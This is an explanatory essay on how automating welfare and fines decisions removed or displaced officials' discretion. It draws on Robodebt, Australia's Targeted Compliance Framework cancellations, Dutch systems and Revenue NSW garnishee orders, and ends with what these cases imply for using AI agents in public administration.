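# What removing human discretion from automated administrative decisions teaches about delegating to AI agents

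## What discretion is and where automation moves it

An administrative decision is a decision by a public body, under legal powers, about a particular person's rights, payments or duties. Examples include granting a student loan, fining a driver and demanding repayment of a benefit. Agencies that make such decisions in bulk have used computers for decades, and many now use automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes the decision, or a step in it, without a person judging that case. Several official inquiries have since found that removing officials' discretion, their power to judge individual cases, contributed to serious harm. The most fully documented cases are Australian, and include Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged incomes to raise debts against benefit recipients. Governments are now beginning to try out AI agents, which exercise a kind of judgement. Whether an agent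 would restore the discretion that older systems removed depends on which kind they removed, because the word covers several different things.

### From claim to review

Suppose a woman who has lost her job claims a benefit. A caseworker, a public employee or contractor who handles individual cases, collects the evidence: her form, her payslips and perhaps tax office records. Someone then makes findings of fact from it, such as what she earned in a given fortnight and whether she lives with a partner. The Administrative Review Council's *Best Practice Guide 3*, written for Australian officials, covers this stage. Once the facts are found, the law often fixes the outcome, because a certain income yields a certain rate of payment. Sometimes the law provides only that the agency "may" do something, and then a person has to choose. The agency sends the claimant a notice and, where the law requires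 them, its reasons. The Administrative Review Council's *Best Practice Guide* (2025) covers statements of reasons. If she disagrees, she can ask for review, in which the agency, a tribunal or a court reconsiders the decision.

The caseworker may hold no legal power. Australian social security law gives the main powers to the Secretary, who heads the department and acts through delegates, officials with the legal power to make decisions on someone else's behalf. Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian benefits, instructs its staff in *Special circumstances debt waivers* that a delegate's authority to forgive a debt depends on the amount. A caseworker without enough authority has to escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more. The Queensland bar's journal *Hearsay* explains that, on review, a tribunal can usually replace the agency's decision with its own, while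 a court considers only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was a good one.

Some statutes also allow computers to make decisions. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the minister's decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for its operation. Services Australia refers its staff to a similar provision, section 6A of a 1999 Act.

### What counts as discretion

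Discretion is the power to choose, based on the individual case, among outcomes that the rules leave open. An official who must pay everyone below a certain income has no discretion, even if the income is hard to work out. If the rules let the official choose whom to pay, the official has discretion but doesn't use it when giving everyone the same answer without looking at each case.

The legal philosopher Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, separated a weak sense of the word from a strong one. People have discretion in the weak sense when a standard binds them but they need judgement to apply it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a sergeant under orders to form a team of his most experienced soldiers. He has to think about who they are, and he can get it wrong. In the strong sense, whoever granted the discretion has set no standard for the choice: the order is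 to pick five men, and any five will do. (Dworkin also counted as weak the case of an official whose ruling nobody can overturn, such as a baseball umpire.)

Most discretionary powers in benefit law fall between the sergeant's two orders. A delegate who may forgive a debt in "special circumstances" has a standard to follow, but Services Australia acknowledges to its staff that what one person or tribunal sees as special, another may not. Two conscientious delegates can therefore reach different decisions without either breaking the law.

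Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, compared this legal view with those of other disciplines and found that the concept has many facets. The political scientist Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, looked at police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal with the public face to face. He argued that their decisions, routines and shortcuts effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended. He thought rules leave some cases unsettled because some situations are too complicated to write instructions for and others call for a response to the person. Adding rules may not help. American welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic of them and had to be selective about the rest.

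Lipsky describes how the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, adopted a rule in 1968 meant to end personal choice in assigning flats. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Employees who wanted to keep favouring elderly white tenants stretched the exceptions, coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and found their files while others stayed lost. The rule left staff enough discretion to defeat a civil-rights reform.

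Discretion is distinct from fact-finding, override, review and error correction, though people often confuse them. Finding facts takes judgement, but the answer, such as whether a claimant earned money in a given fortnight, does not depend on what the official would prefer. Override is a person's power to replace a system's result with a different decision before it takes effect. An official can use it to exercise discretion or merely to correct a bad calculation. Review comes later, when the claimant may already have lost the money. Error correction involves no choice, since an agency that has used the wrong income figure ought to fix it whatever anyone thinks of the claimant. Even this can be hard to do in software. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, found Dutch systems in which staff could not delete a coded decision that the agency had since withdrawn and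 could only attach a note that it was wrong.

### Four powers, and two cases to try them on

Someone who complains that a computer has taken away officials' discretion may have any of four powers in mind:

- judging facts, which means deciding what the evidence shows and whether to believe it;
- choosing the consequence, where the law permits more than one;
- assessing individual need, for example how many hours of home care a disabled person requires;
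- noticing or objecting when something is wrong with a case, or with the instructions, and telling someone who can act.

Only choosing the consequence always fits the definition of discretion given above. Judging facts is discretion in Dworkin's weak sense, and assessing need usually combines fact-finding with choice. Noticing requires no legal power, so a receptionist can do it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, take from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka the idea that officials' varied moral outlooks make questioning orders and whistle-blowing possible. They add that better information processing cannot replace this variety and may threaten it. Their argument is theoretical and not based on measurements, but it explains why counting decisions can miss part of what caseworkers do.

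Dutch speeding fines are a simple example of how automation moves discretion. Until 1990, according to Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, a police officer stopped the car, assessed the driver and often gave only a warning. If the driver got a ticket and did not pay, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge then reviewed it. Then the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and built a computer system around cameras. Cameras now establish the facts, and legislators have set the penalties in advance, so driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed amount regardless of the circumstances. The driver's need hardly counts, although a prosecutor could once ask why the driver was in a hurry. Officials' ability to notice problems with a case has suffered most. A prosecutor used to be able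 to reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing, but by 2002 the law no longer permitted that. At first the collection agency did not even print its telephone number on the penalty notice. Drivers could still appeal, but a person saw the case only if they did.

It is unclear how much was lost. Lipsky listed traffic duty among the tasks that involve little discretion, which seems inconsistent with the Dutch officer's use of warnings. That officer's discretion was largely the freedom to go easier on drivers who made a good impression, and some people will not regret losing it.

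A request to waive a benefit debt for hardship is much harder to automate. In Australia, hardship alone is not enough for a waiver, according to the Department of Social Services' *Waiver of debt on the basis of special circumstances*. The delegate must judge the facts, above all whether the debtor "knowingly" gave false information. The delegate must also choose whether to waive the whole debt, waive 20% or half of it, write it off temporarily until she can pay, or recover it now. That choice depends partly on her need, including her health, her housing and whether she has a violent partner, and staff can bring in a social worker to help assess it. Staff must also consider a waiver when they first raise the debt, so they may notice that she qualifies before she has heard of the rule.

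The law could have been written differently. In Northern Ireland, hardship alone can be grounds for waiving recovery of an overpayment, but Law Centre NI's *Overpayments In Social Security & The Discretionary Waiver* (2023) warns advisers that the department assumes every recovery causes some hardship. A family therefore has to set out its full income and spending and show that recovery would affect it significantly.

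### From the front line to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis trace how Dutch officials gradually lost their discretion over student grants. At first, the officials decided almost everything. They gave young women less, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department turned down a student whom he had seen arriving by car. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials were pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed, though formally they could still override it. A new Act in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and after that a person examined an application only if the student objected.

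The paper sorts agencies into three types along this path. A street-level bureaucracy is the kind Lipsky described. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff work through a computer that assesses the case. In a system-level bureaucracy, routine cases are processed without staff.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
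| Backbone of the organisation | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion the law leaves to staff | Ample | Little | None |

Bovens and Zouridis see benefits in this change as well as losses. The software cannot look out of the window to see who owns a car. They also cite Dutch research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported the whole decision. Most of the errors came where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. But they worry about who now makes the choices. Software needs definite terms, so where a statute is vague, designers and the lawyers who work with them have to decide what it means. For example, the builders of the student finance system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

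The Australian waiver rule shows how such a choice would arise. The Department of Social Services tells decision-makers that "knowingly" means actual knowledge and does not include reckless disregard, but Services Australia tells its staff that a recklessly indifferent debtor may count as having acted knowingly. A delegate deciding one debtor's case can look up the tribunal rulings and work out which reading is right. A programmer would have to pick one reading for every debtor.

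Eighteen years later, Zouridis and colleagues found that the shift had gone further. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. People handled the rest, largely cases that fraud-risk rules or gaps in the data had excluded from automatic processing, so whoever set the rules also chose which cases a person would see. Data analysts, who look for patterns across all the files, had also gained wide discretion. A minister or senior manager still had formal authority and had to approve each new application or link between systems. It is unclear how much that approval restrains the designers, because in both case studies even the agencies' own IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

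The same chapter reports contrary evidence from Jorna and Wagenaar, who found in two Dutch cases that front-line staff kept room for interpretation and that computers had only hidden it from everyone else. The argument is also about large offices that process standard cases under detailed law, and if/then rules suit that work far better than they suit teaching or nursing. Australia has nonetheless tried to extend the model to services that used to depend on conversation. In *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, Considine, McGann and colleagues (2022) describe an employment service, planned for mid-2022, in which fixed rules would generate a jobseeker's plan and jobseekers would automatically get demerit points for missing requirements. They accept that caseworkers' own assumptions can bias a service, and expect automation to make it more consistent but somewhat less responsive to personal circumstances.

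Automation therefore moves discretion from caseworkers to designers more often than it removes it, but the discretion changes in the process. Designers choose once, for whole classes of people, before any of those people has applied. They probably have more power over outcomes than any caseworker, but they can't exercise it "in the light of the individual case". The power to notice hardly transfers at all, because designers never see a case.

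An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through software tools. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-part scale with hand-coded programs, whose rules people write in advance, at one end and agents at the other. A hand-coded program for debt waivers would need a definition of "special circumstances" before it could run, and would treat any two debtors with the same entries alike. An agent could read the debtor's letter, look up her record, ask for a bank statement and propose waiving half the debt, interpreting the phrase afresh in each case. This makes it more like Lipsky's caseworker than the Dutch fines computer. It differs from the caseworker in that even experts cannot properly inspect the logic it has learned, and an outside company will usually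 have trained the underlying model. Estonia is already rebuilding Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-written rules, around a language model that can query state databases to answer citizens' questions.

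## Judging facts: Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt mainly removed the first of the four powers, judging facts. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, later Services Australia, used tax records to raise debts against current and former benefit recipients. Officials had no discretion over the amounts, because the Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight. Anyone who knew those earnings could work out the payment, but finding them out was difficult. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how the department stopped doing this work and why the scheme lasted four years.

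### How officials checked a suspected overpayment

Employers told the tax office once a year what they had paid each worker. The department had long compared those figures with the income that people declared while on benefit. A mismatch, which it called a discrepancy, was only a reason to look further. The tax figure covered a whole year, or however long the employer said the job had lasted, so it could not show what someone had earned in each fortnight they claimed.

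Before 2015, officers reviewed about 20,000 of these files a year by hand. According to the Royal Commission's description in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), an officer looked through the person's file, contacted the person, and then required payment details from the employer. Payslips or payroll records would show which fortnights the wages belonged to, and the officer could conclude that there was no debt.

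Officers sometimes used averaging, which means dividing the annual figure evenly among the fortnights. The Royal Commission accepted that this could be legitimate, according to a summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Officers used it fairly rarely, usually with the person's agreement and alongside other information that made the result believable. If a shop assistant confirmed that she had worked the same hours all year, dividing her annual pay by 26 would give roughly the right answer. Officers had to work out whether a person's work was that regular.

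### What the new scheme removed

Robodebt made the tax figure the main evidence. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Royal Commission's comparison of the new procedure with the old one. Under the new procedure, the department could act on the figure even though neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. It sent the recipient a gross income figure and a period of employment, which might not match the time actually worked, and told the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the recipient did not explain it, or the system did not accept the explanation, the computer averaged the figure over the period and raised a debt for every fortnight in which the result was too high. It did the same if the recipient agreed with the figure, so someone who truthfully confirmed their earnings for the year could receive a false debt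 as a result.

According to the Royal Commission's report, as cited in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), no person played a meaningful part in calculating these debts or notifying people of them once the online version was running. The Commission called the software "extremely rigid" because it would keep applying its fixed rules until somebody changed them, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Officers could not easily correct it either. A staff whistleblower reported that officers were not allowed to check its results against evidence that the person or the employer had already supplied.

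This reversed the burden of proof. Normally whoever claims that a debt exists has to prove it, and under the old procedure an officer had to gather enough evidence to establish an overpayment. Under Robodebt the department asserted a debt and the recipient had to disprove it, for periods up to five years earlier. The Royal Commission thought this plainly unreasonable, because nobody had told people when they declared their income that they might have to prove it again years later. The department also left recipients to get records from their employers, though it had the legal power to demand them and recipients did not. Recipients who failed were usually charged the debt plus a 10% "recovery fee".

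The department knew before the launch how often people would fail to respond. In May and June 2015 it tested the procedure on 2,600 recipients, with staff doing by hand what the online system would later do. About 60% did not respond, far more than the department had assumed when it estimated the savings. The Royal Commission inferred that at full scale about 60% of cases would end in debts that were probably wrong because they were based on averaging. A failure to respond is not evidence of what someone earned, since the person might be homeless, ill or living somewhere with a poor internet connection. Under the old procedure an officer would then have asked the employer, but the new procedure treated the lack of a response as grounds for a debt.

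### Why averaging produced false debts

A simplified income test might let people on benefits earn A$150 a fortnight, then reduce their payment by 50 cents for each further dollar. A woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, when she earns nothing. She declares this correctly and receives the full payment. Her employer reports paying her A$19,500 but wrongly lists the whole year as her period of employment. Averaging divides the total by 26 and assigns her A$750 in every fortnight.

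| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her situation | In work | On benefit |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$750 | A$750 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None, as she was not claiming | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | None, as she was not claiming | A$300 |

The averaged income exceeds the A$150 allowance by A$600, and the A$300 is half of that excess. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of A$3,900, and a 10% penalty would bring it to A$4,290. But she owes nothing, and neither she nor her employer has given a wrong amount. The answer to one question, "When did you stop working?", would have shown there was no overpayment.

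The size of the error depends on the employment dates the employer reports. If the employer had reported that the job lasted 13 fortnights, the computer would have put all her wages into those fortnights and found no debt. Averaging can also understate a debt. Suppose a man stays on benefit all year and earns A$600 every second fortnight. On the same test, he should lose A$225 in each of the 13 fortnights when he works, or A$2,925 over the year. Averaging gives him A$300 in all 26 fortnights and takes away A$75 in each, or A$1,950 over the year. If he had declared none of his wages, the agency would have claimed A$975 too little.

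Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings through the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Students are an obvious case, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff calculated by hand. This figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have been enough to rule out averaging as the default.

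### Scale, court cases and compensation

The first round covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. According to the Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week shortly before Christmas 2016. Its officers had previously reviewed about that many files in a year.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the final settlement, gives the fullest recent count. The government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, including by cutting their current benefits, taking their tax refunds and drawing on their bank accounts. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died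 by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions at the time, set aside some of these debts in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017 it ruled averaging unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it kept using averaging. Tribunal members could judge the facts of the cases that reached them, but nobody in the department applied their reasoning to the other cases.

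Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. The first, a woman named Masterton, sued in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt within days. The second, Deanna Amato, sued in June. The Royal Commission found that the government tried in both cases to avoid a ruling on whether averaging was lawful. By October its counsel had advised that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. It conceded her case late that year, so the court never heard full argument on the point. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. The same day, lawyers for other recipients began a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*.

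In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, it repaid A$746 million and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The class action then settled for A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for certain group members. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 and called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. According to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021), he remarked that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

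The Royal Commission uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The documents gave the lawyers grounds to allege misfeasance in public office, which is a civil wrong. To prove it, a claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that the official knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. He wrote that if the illegality was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. Because the case settled, no court has ruled on whether any official committed misfeasance.

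The new settlement is worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to about that amount. People from whom the department recovered money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, unless a later recalculation found that they owed at least as much as it had recovered. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Some relatives and others close to people who died can also claim. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments as expected from October 2026 to March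 2027 and individual payments from mid-2028.

The settlement pays nothing to people who responded to a Robodebt letter with their income details if the department then calculated their debt from those details rather than by averaging. They too had to find old records and prove their earnings, but the settlement compensates people for unlawful averaging, not for the reversed burden of proof.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (March 2026) found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four did not engage in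 corrupt conduct. The agency referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### How much the loss of judgement explains

The Royal Commission concluded on page 488 of its report that the early automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. This conclusion concerns the automation that the scheme used at the outset, and "a key factor" leaves room for others, so the claim is narrower than people sometimes think.

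Averaging was unlawful whether staff or software did it, and staff did a good deal of it. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts a manual programme as the first version of Robodebt. That programme started in July 2015, a year before the online system, and the department's use of averaging rose dramatically while staff were still handling the cases. At least one of them, a compliance officer, warned that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt. Human handling was therefore not enough to prevent false debts when the procedure was to average.

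But the bad rule is hard to separate from the loss of officers' judgement. The rule was unlawful because it substituted an assumption for evidence about each fortnight, which officers used to collect and weigh. Averaging had been defensible when an officer first checked that it suited the person, but not when the department applied it to anyone who failed to explain a discrepancy.

Lawyers at Social Services warned in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the Act, and in early 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. If Parliament had legalised averaging, the debts would have been valid, but the woman in the example would still have had to repay A$3,900 for months when she had no wages. The Royal Commission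 criticised this unfairness separately from the illegality. The illegality explains why the government eventually had to refund the money, but it accounts for much less of what people went through before then.

Savings targets drove the scheme and led the department to remove the checks. The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. At 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 43 years to review the first 866,857 discrepancies. The predicted savings therefore depended on doing nearly everything online and involving department staff as little as possible. The Royal Commission doubted that there was so much money to recover, since officers had probably already found most of the overpayments in the files they had reviewed.

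The targets did some of their harm by getting rid of fact-finding, and to that extent they caused the loss of judgement and are not a rival explanation. They did harm in other ways too. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department but did not send it to her. The Royal Commission thought that either she had heard the results orally, preferring not to have them in writing, or staff had been afraid to give her bad news. Ministers and Parliament also made the consequences of owing a debt harsher by extending interest charges, abolishing the six-year limit on recovery and letting the department stop some debtors from leaving the country. A caseworker with full power to judge facts could have prevented many false debts but could not have changed these policies.

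The pressure to save money remains. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it. Carney, a law professor who had decided a case against the department, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

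Later versions of the scheme offer a partial test because they restored some human involvement. In early 2017, after heavy public criticism, the minister required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary and agency workers to handle enquiries. Even so, the department used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts between the financial years 2017–18 and 2019–20. The new staff could help people who got in touch, but an officer who approves averaging because someone hasn't replied still doesn't know what that person earned.

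Some figures suggest that the changes helped. About 80% of the first letters the department sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt once it had completed the review. Under the version that began in February 2017, about 48% of people who got a first letter had no debt raised, so the share with a debt was probably nearer to half. But the department had changed several things at once and may have been writing to different kinds of people, so the drop is weak evidence for the value of human contact in particular.

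Officers might also have prevented harm that debts could cause even when they were correct. The Royal Commission found that the automated process was very poor at recognising vulnerable people. The department relied on markers in their files, and it had decided that the markers for released prisoners and for people with heavy caring responsibilities were not relevant. An officer on the telephone might have noticed that someone was in distress and held off, but contact with staff did not always protect people. The department learned in 2015 that one man, who later died, had depression and suicidal thoughts, yet his file still had no marker.

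The loss of fact-finding probably explains most of the false debts. It does less to explain why the scheme continued for two and a half years after its faults became public in early 2017. During that time, senior officials had legal advice and tribunal rulings and chose not to act on them.

With reliable pay records for each fortnight, software could have calculated the debts correctly without an officer, since the Act left nothing to decide once the earnings were known. The department averaged income because the tax office held annual totals. In 2015 the fortnightly records were in people's payslips and their employers' payroll systems, and somebody had to ask for them.

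## Choosing the consequence: when "may" is treated as "must"

The problem in Robodebt was about facts, but many powers also require a choice. If an Act provides that an agency "may" stop the payments of anyone who keeps missing appointments without a good excuse, the delegate first has to establish whether the person kept missing appointments and had a good excuse. The delegate then has to decide whether stopping the money is the right response in this person's case. A delegate who skips the second question has not made the decision the Act requires, even if every finding of fact is correct.

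Lawyers call this mistake fettering, which means unlawfully treating a discretion as if a fixed rule had already settled its outcome. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) describes a dispute over seizures from bank accounts in which the lawyers disagreed about a good deal, but agreed that an agency may have a policy telling staff what it would ordinarily do. The policy has to be consistent with the Act and leave staff free to depart from it when the facts call for that. An agency may therefore tell staff that it normally cancels a payment after the third failure, but not that it always does. Software that cancels a payment whenever someone records a third failure is applying the "always" rule, even if the written guidance says "normally".

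### Automatic cancellation in Australia

Australia ran software of this kind in its Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018 and penalises unemployed people on benefits who don't meet their "mutual obligations", such as applying for a certain number of jobs and attending appointments. A contracted employment service provider sets these tasks for most recipients. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report on an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, describes how the penalties build up.

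Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, the provider interviews them to check whether the tasks are suitable, and after five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it finds them capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the "Penalty Zone". There the first failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels their payment, so they go four weeks without it and then have to reapply. In 2025 most single recipients received less than A$840 a fortnight, while one estimate put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

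Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 made it compulsory to cancel a person's payment if a Services Australia delegate was satisfied that the person had persistently failed to meet their obligations and did not accept that they had a reasonable excuse. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may". According to the memorandum accompanying the bill, the Secretary could now choose not to cancel a payment where the penalty would have no practical effect or was otherwise not the appropriate response. An earlier version of the memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. That person may have overslept and have no excuse, but there is an obvious case for not taking away a month's income.

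The Act did not change practice, and delegates went on judging excuses. If they accepted an excuse, they recorded that and the payment continued, but if they rejected it, they recorded a failure and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system constrained delegates from exercising the new discretion and that delegates did not consider exercising it. A person therefore judged the excuse in every case, but nobody considered whether a failure should lead to cancellation.

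These cancellations had affected 964 people by the time the department in charge paused them on 4 July 2024. A further 45 people then wrongly lost their payments through automatic cancellations under a different power, section 42AM, which applies to people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. The department paused cancellations under that power too in September.

### Why nobody noticed for so long

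The department was the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which had itself drafted the policy behind the amendment. It believed the amendment would bring the Act into line with existing practice, so it planned no software changes. Its policy team assumed that the legal team knew the cancellations were automatic, while the legal team assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied. DEWR later explained that the lawyers had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

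Services Australia came closest to catching the error. In April 2021 it saw a draft of the bill, asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and wrote that a meeting was "critically important". It met with DEWR four days later. DEWR repeated that nothing was supposed to change, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

Both agencies also had quality checks, but they were aimed at other kinds of mistake. DEWR tested whether new software followed its business rules, the written instructions that programmers work from, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested it against the law. Services Australia had a procedure for finding decisions that the legislation did not support, but the agency took automatic cancellation to be lawful, so the cancellations would not have stood out.

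Outside lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice about it, received a draft in March 2024, and did not pause the cancellations until July. It did not announce the pause at the time, and did not tell the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but thought the draft advice gave it enough to act on. He wrote that DEWR had apparently chosen to pass the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it itself. This seems fair, because DEWR could easily have resumed cancellations if the lawyers had turned out to be wrong, but could not undo the effects of leaving someone without money for four weeks.

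Parliament had foreseen some of the danger. The same 2022 Act required DEWR's Secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on natural justice, transparency and bias for people using online employment services. More than three years later, DEWR still had only a draft. It had delayed the framework after the Robodebt report to wait for a government-wide policy on automated decisions.

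In December 2024 DEWR commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to examine the whole framework. In *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), Deloitte concluded that it could not give assurance that the system followed the law. DEWR's documents listed more than 370 business rules without consistently linking them to a statute or policy, and they mixed rules about people's compliance with rules that only kept the software running. Staff had to reverse-engineer the system to find out how it had handled a particular case. Deloitte received no record of any human decision, although the Act reserved discretionary decisions for the Secretary or a delegate.

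This last finding means that DEWR had no record from which it could show that a delegate had considered whether to cancel. It doesn't mean that people made none of the decisions, since Ombudsman staff watched Services Australia officers interview job seekers. Deloitte also had to reissue its report in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and a mistaken summary of the Amato case, though it stated that its findings were unaffected. The Ombudsman had reached much the same view of the automatic cancellations from his own inquiries.

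### How many decisions would have been different

When officials fail to exercise a discretion, it is usually hard to tell how much it mattered. DEWR's compensation scheme gives a rough answer for the job seekers. DEWR decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if a delegate had applied the discretion lawfully, so its reviewers had to go back through the files and consider the discretion, which nobody had done at the time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published in December, counts 985 unlawful decisions about the 964 people. By 1 December DEWR had recommended immediate compensation for 651 of the decisions, or about two-thirds. The total was A$936,000, an average of roughly A$1,440, or about four weeks' payment.

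Public criticism may have made the reviewers generous, but their files were old and contained little information, which may have led them to turn down people with good cases. Even if the true share were half their estimate, the change from "must" to "may" would have altered the outcome for about a third of these people. That is hard to reconcile with DEWR's belief that the change had no effect.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought this approach to compensation was unfair. People who might have lost their payments anyway had still lost them unlawfully, and to contest a refusal they had to find evidence about events up to three years earlier. He wanted DEWR to ask everyone about all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay. DEWR was in effect compensating people for a wrong result, but the Ombudsman thought they should also have a remedy for never getting a proper decision.

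First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but about 16% of the people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. The automatic step cancelled the payment of everyone who reached it, so it cannot have created the racial disparity. The disparity must have arisen earlier, when providers gave out demerits and officials judged capability and excuses. A delegate who considered each person's circumstances might have reduced or increased the disparity.

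A delegate who did consider whether to cancel a job seeker's payment would often have had little information to use. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that providers passed on minimal, generic notes, and that in the cases he examined the result depended most on how well job seekers could explain their circumstances to an officer they had never dealt with. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that someone could not meet their requirements were based on newly disclosed information. Adding a box marked "cancel or do not cancel" to the software would therefore restore the discretion in law but do little to improve the decisions.

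In *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports A$44 million in new funding to fix the framework, most of it for human decision-makers to consider individual circumstances. In December 2025, DEWR was still manually holding back the cancellations.

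### Money taken from bank accounts

At Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for New South Wales, nobody had to approve even the first step. The agency can recover an unpaid fine with a garnishee order, which requires someone who owes the debtor money, usually a bank, to pay that money to the agency. Originally only courts could make such orders, after considering the debt and the debtor's circumstances. The Fines Act 1996 let the agency make them itself. The agency sends at least three notices about the fine before making an order, but it does not warn the debtor about the order.

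The agency issued 6,905 orders in the 2010–11 financial year. It then began sending them to banks electronically, and from January 2016 software also picked the debtors. In 2017–18 it issued more than 1.5 million. People found out at the supermarket till that they could not pay for their groceries, or that they had no money for the bus home. Some had been living on benefits. For a time, the agency initially refunded A$100 in cases of hardship and required a written request for anything more.

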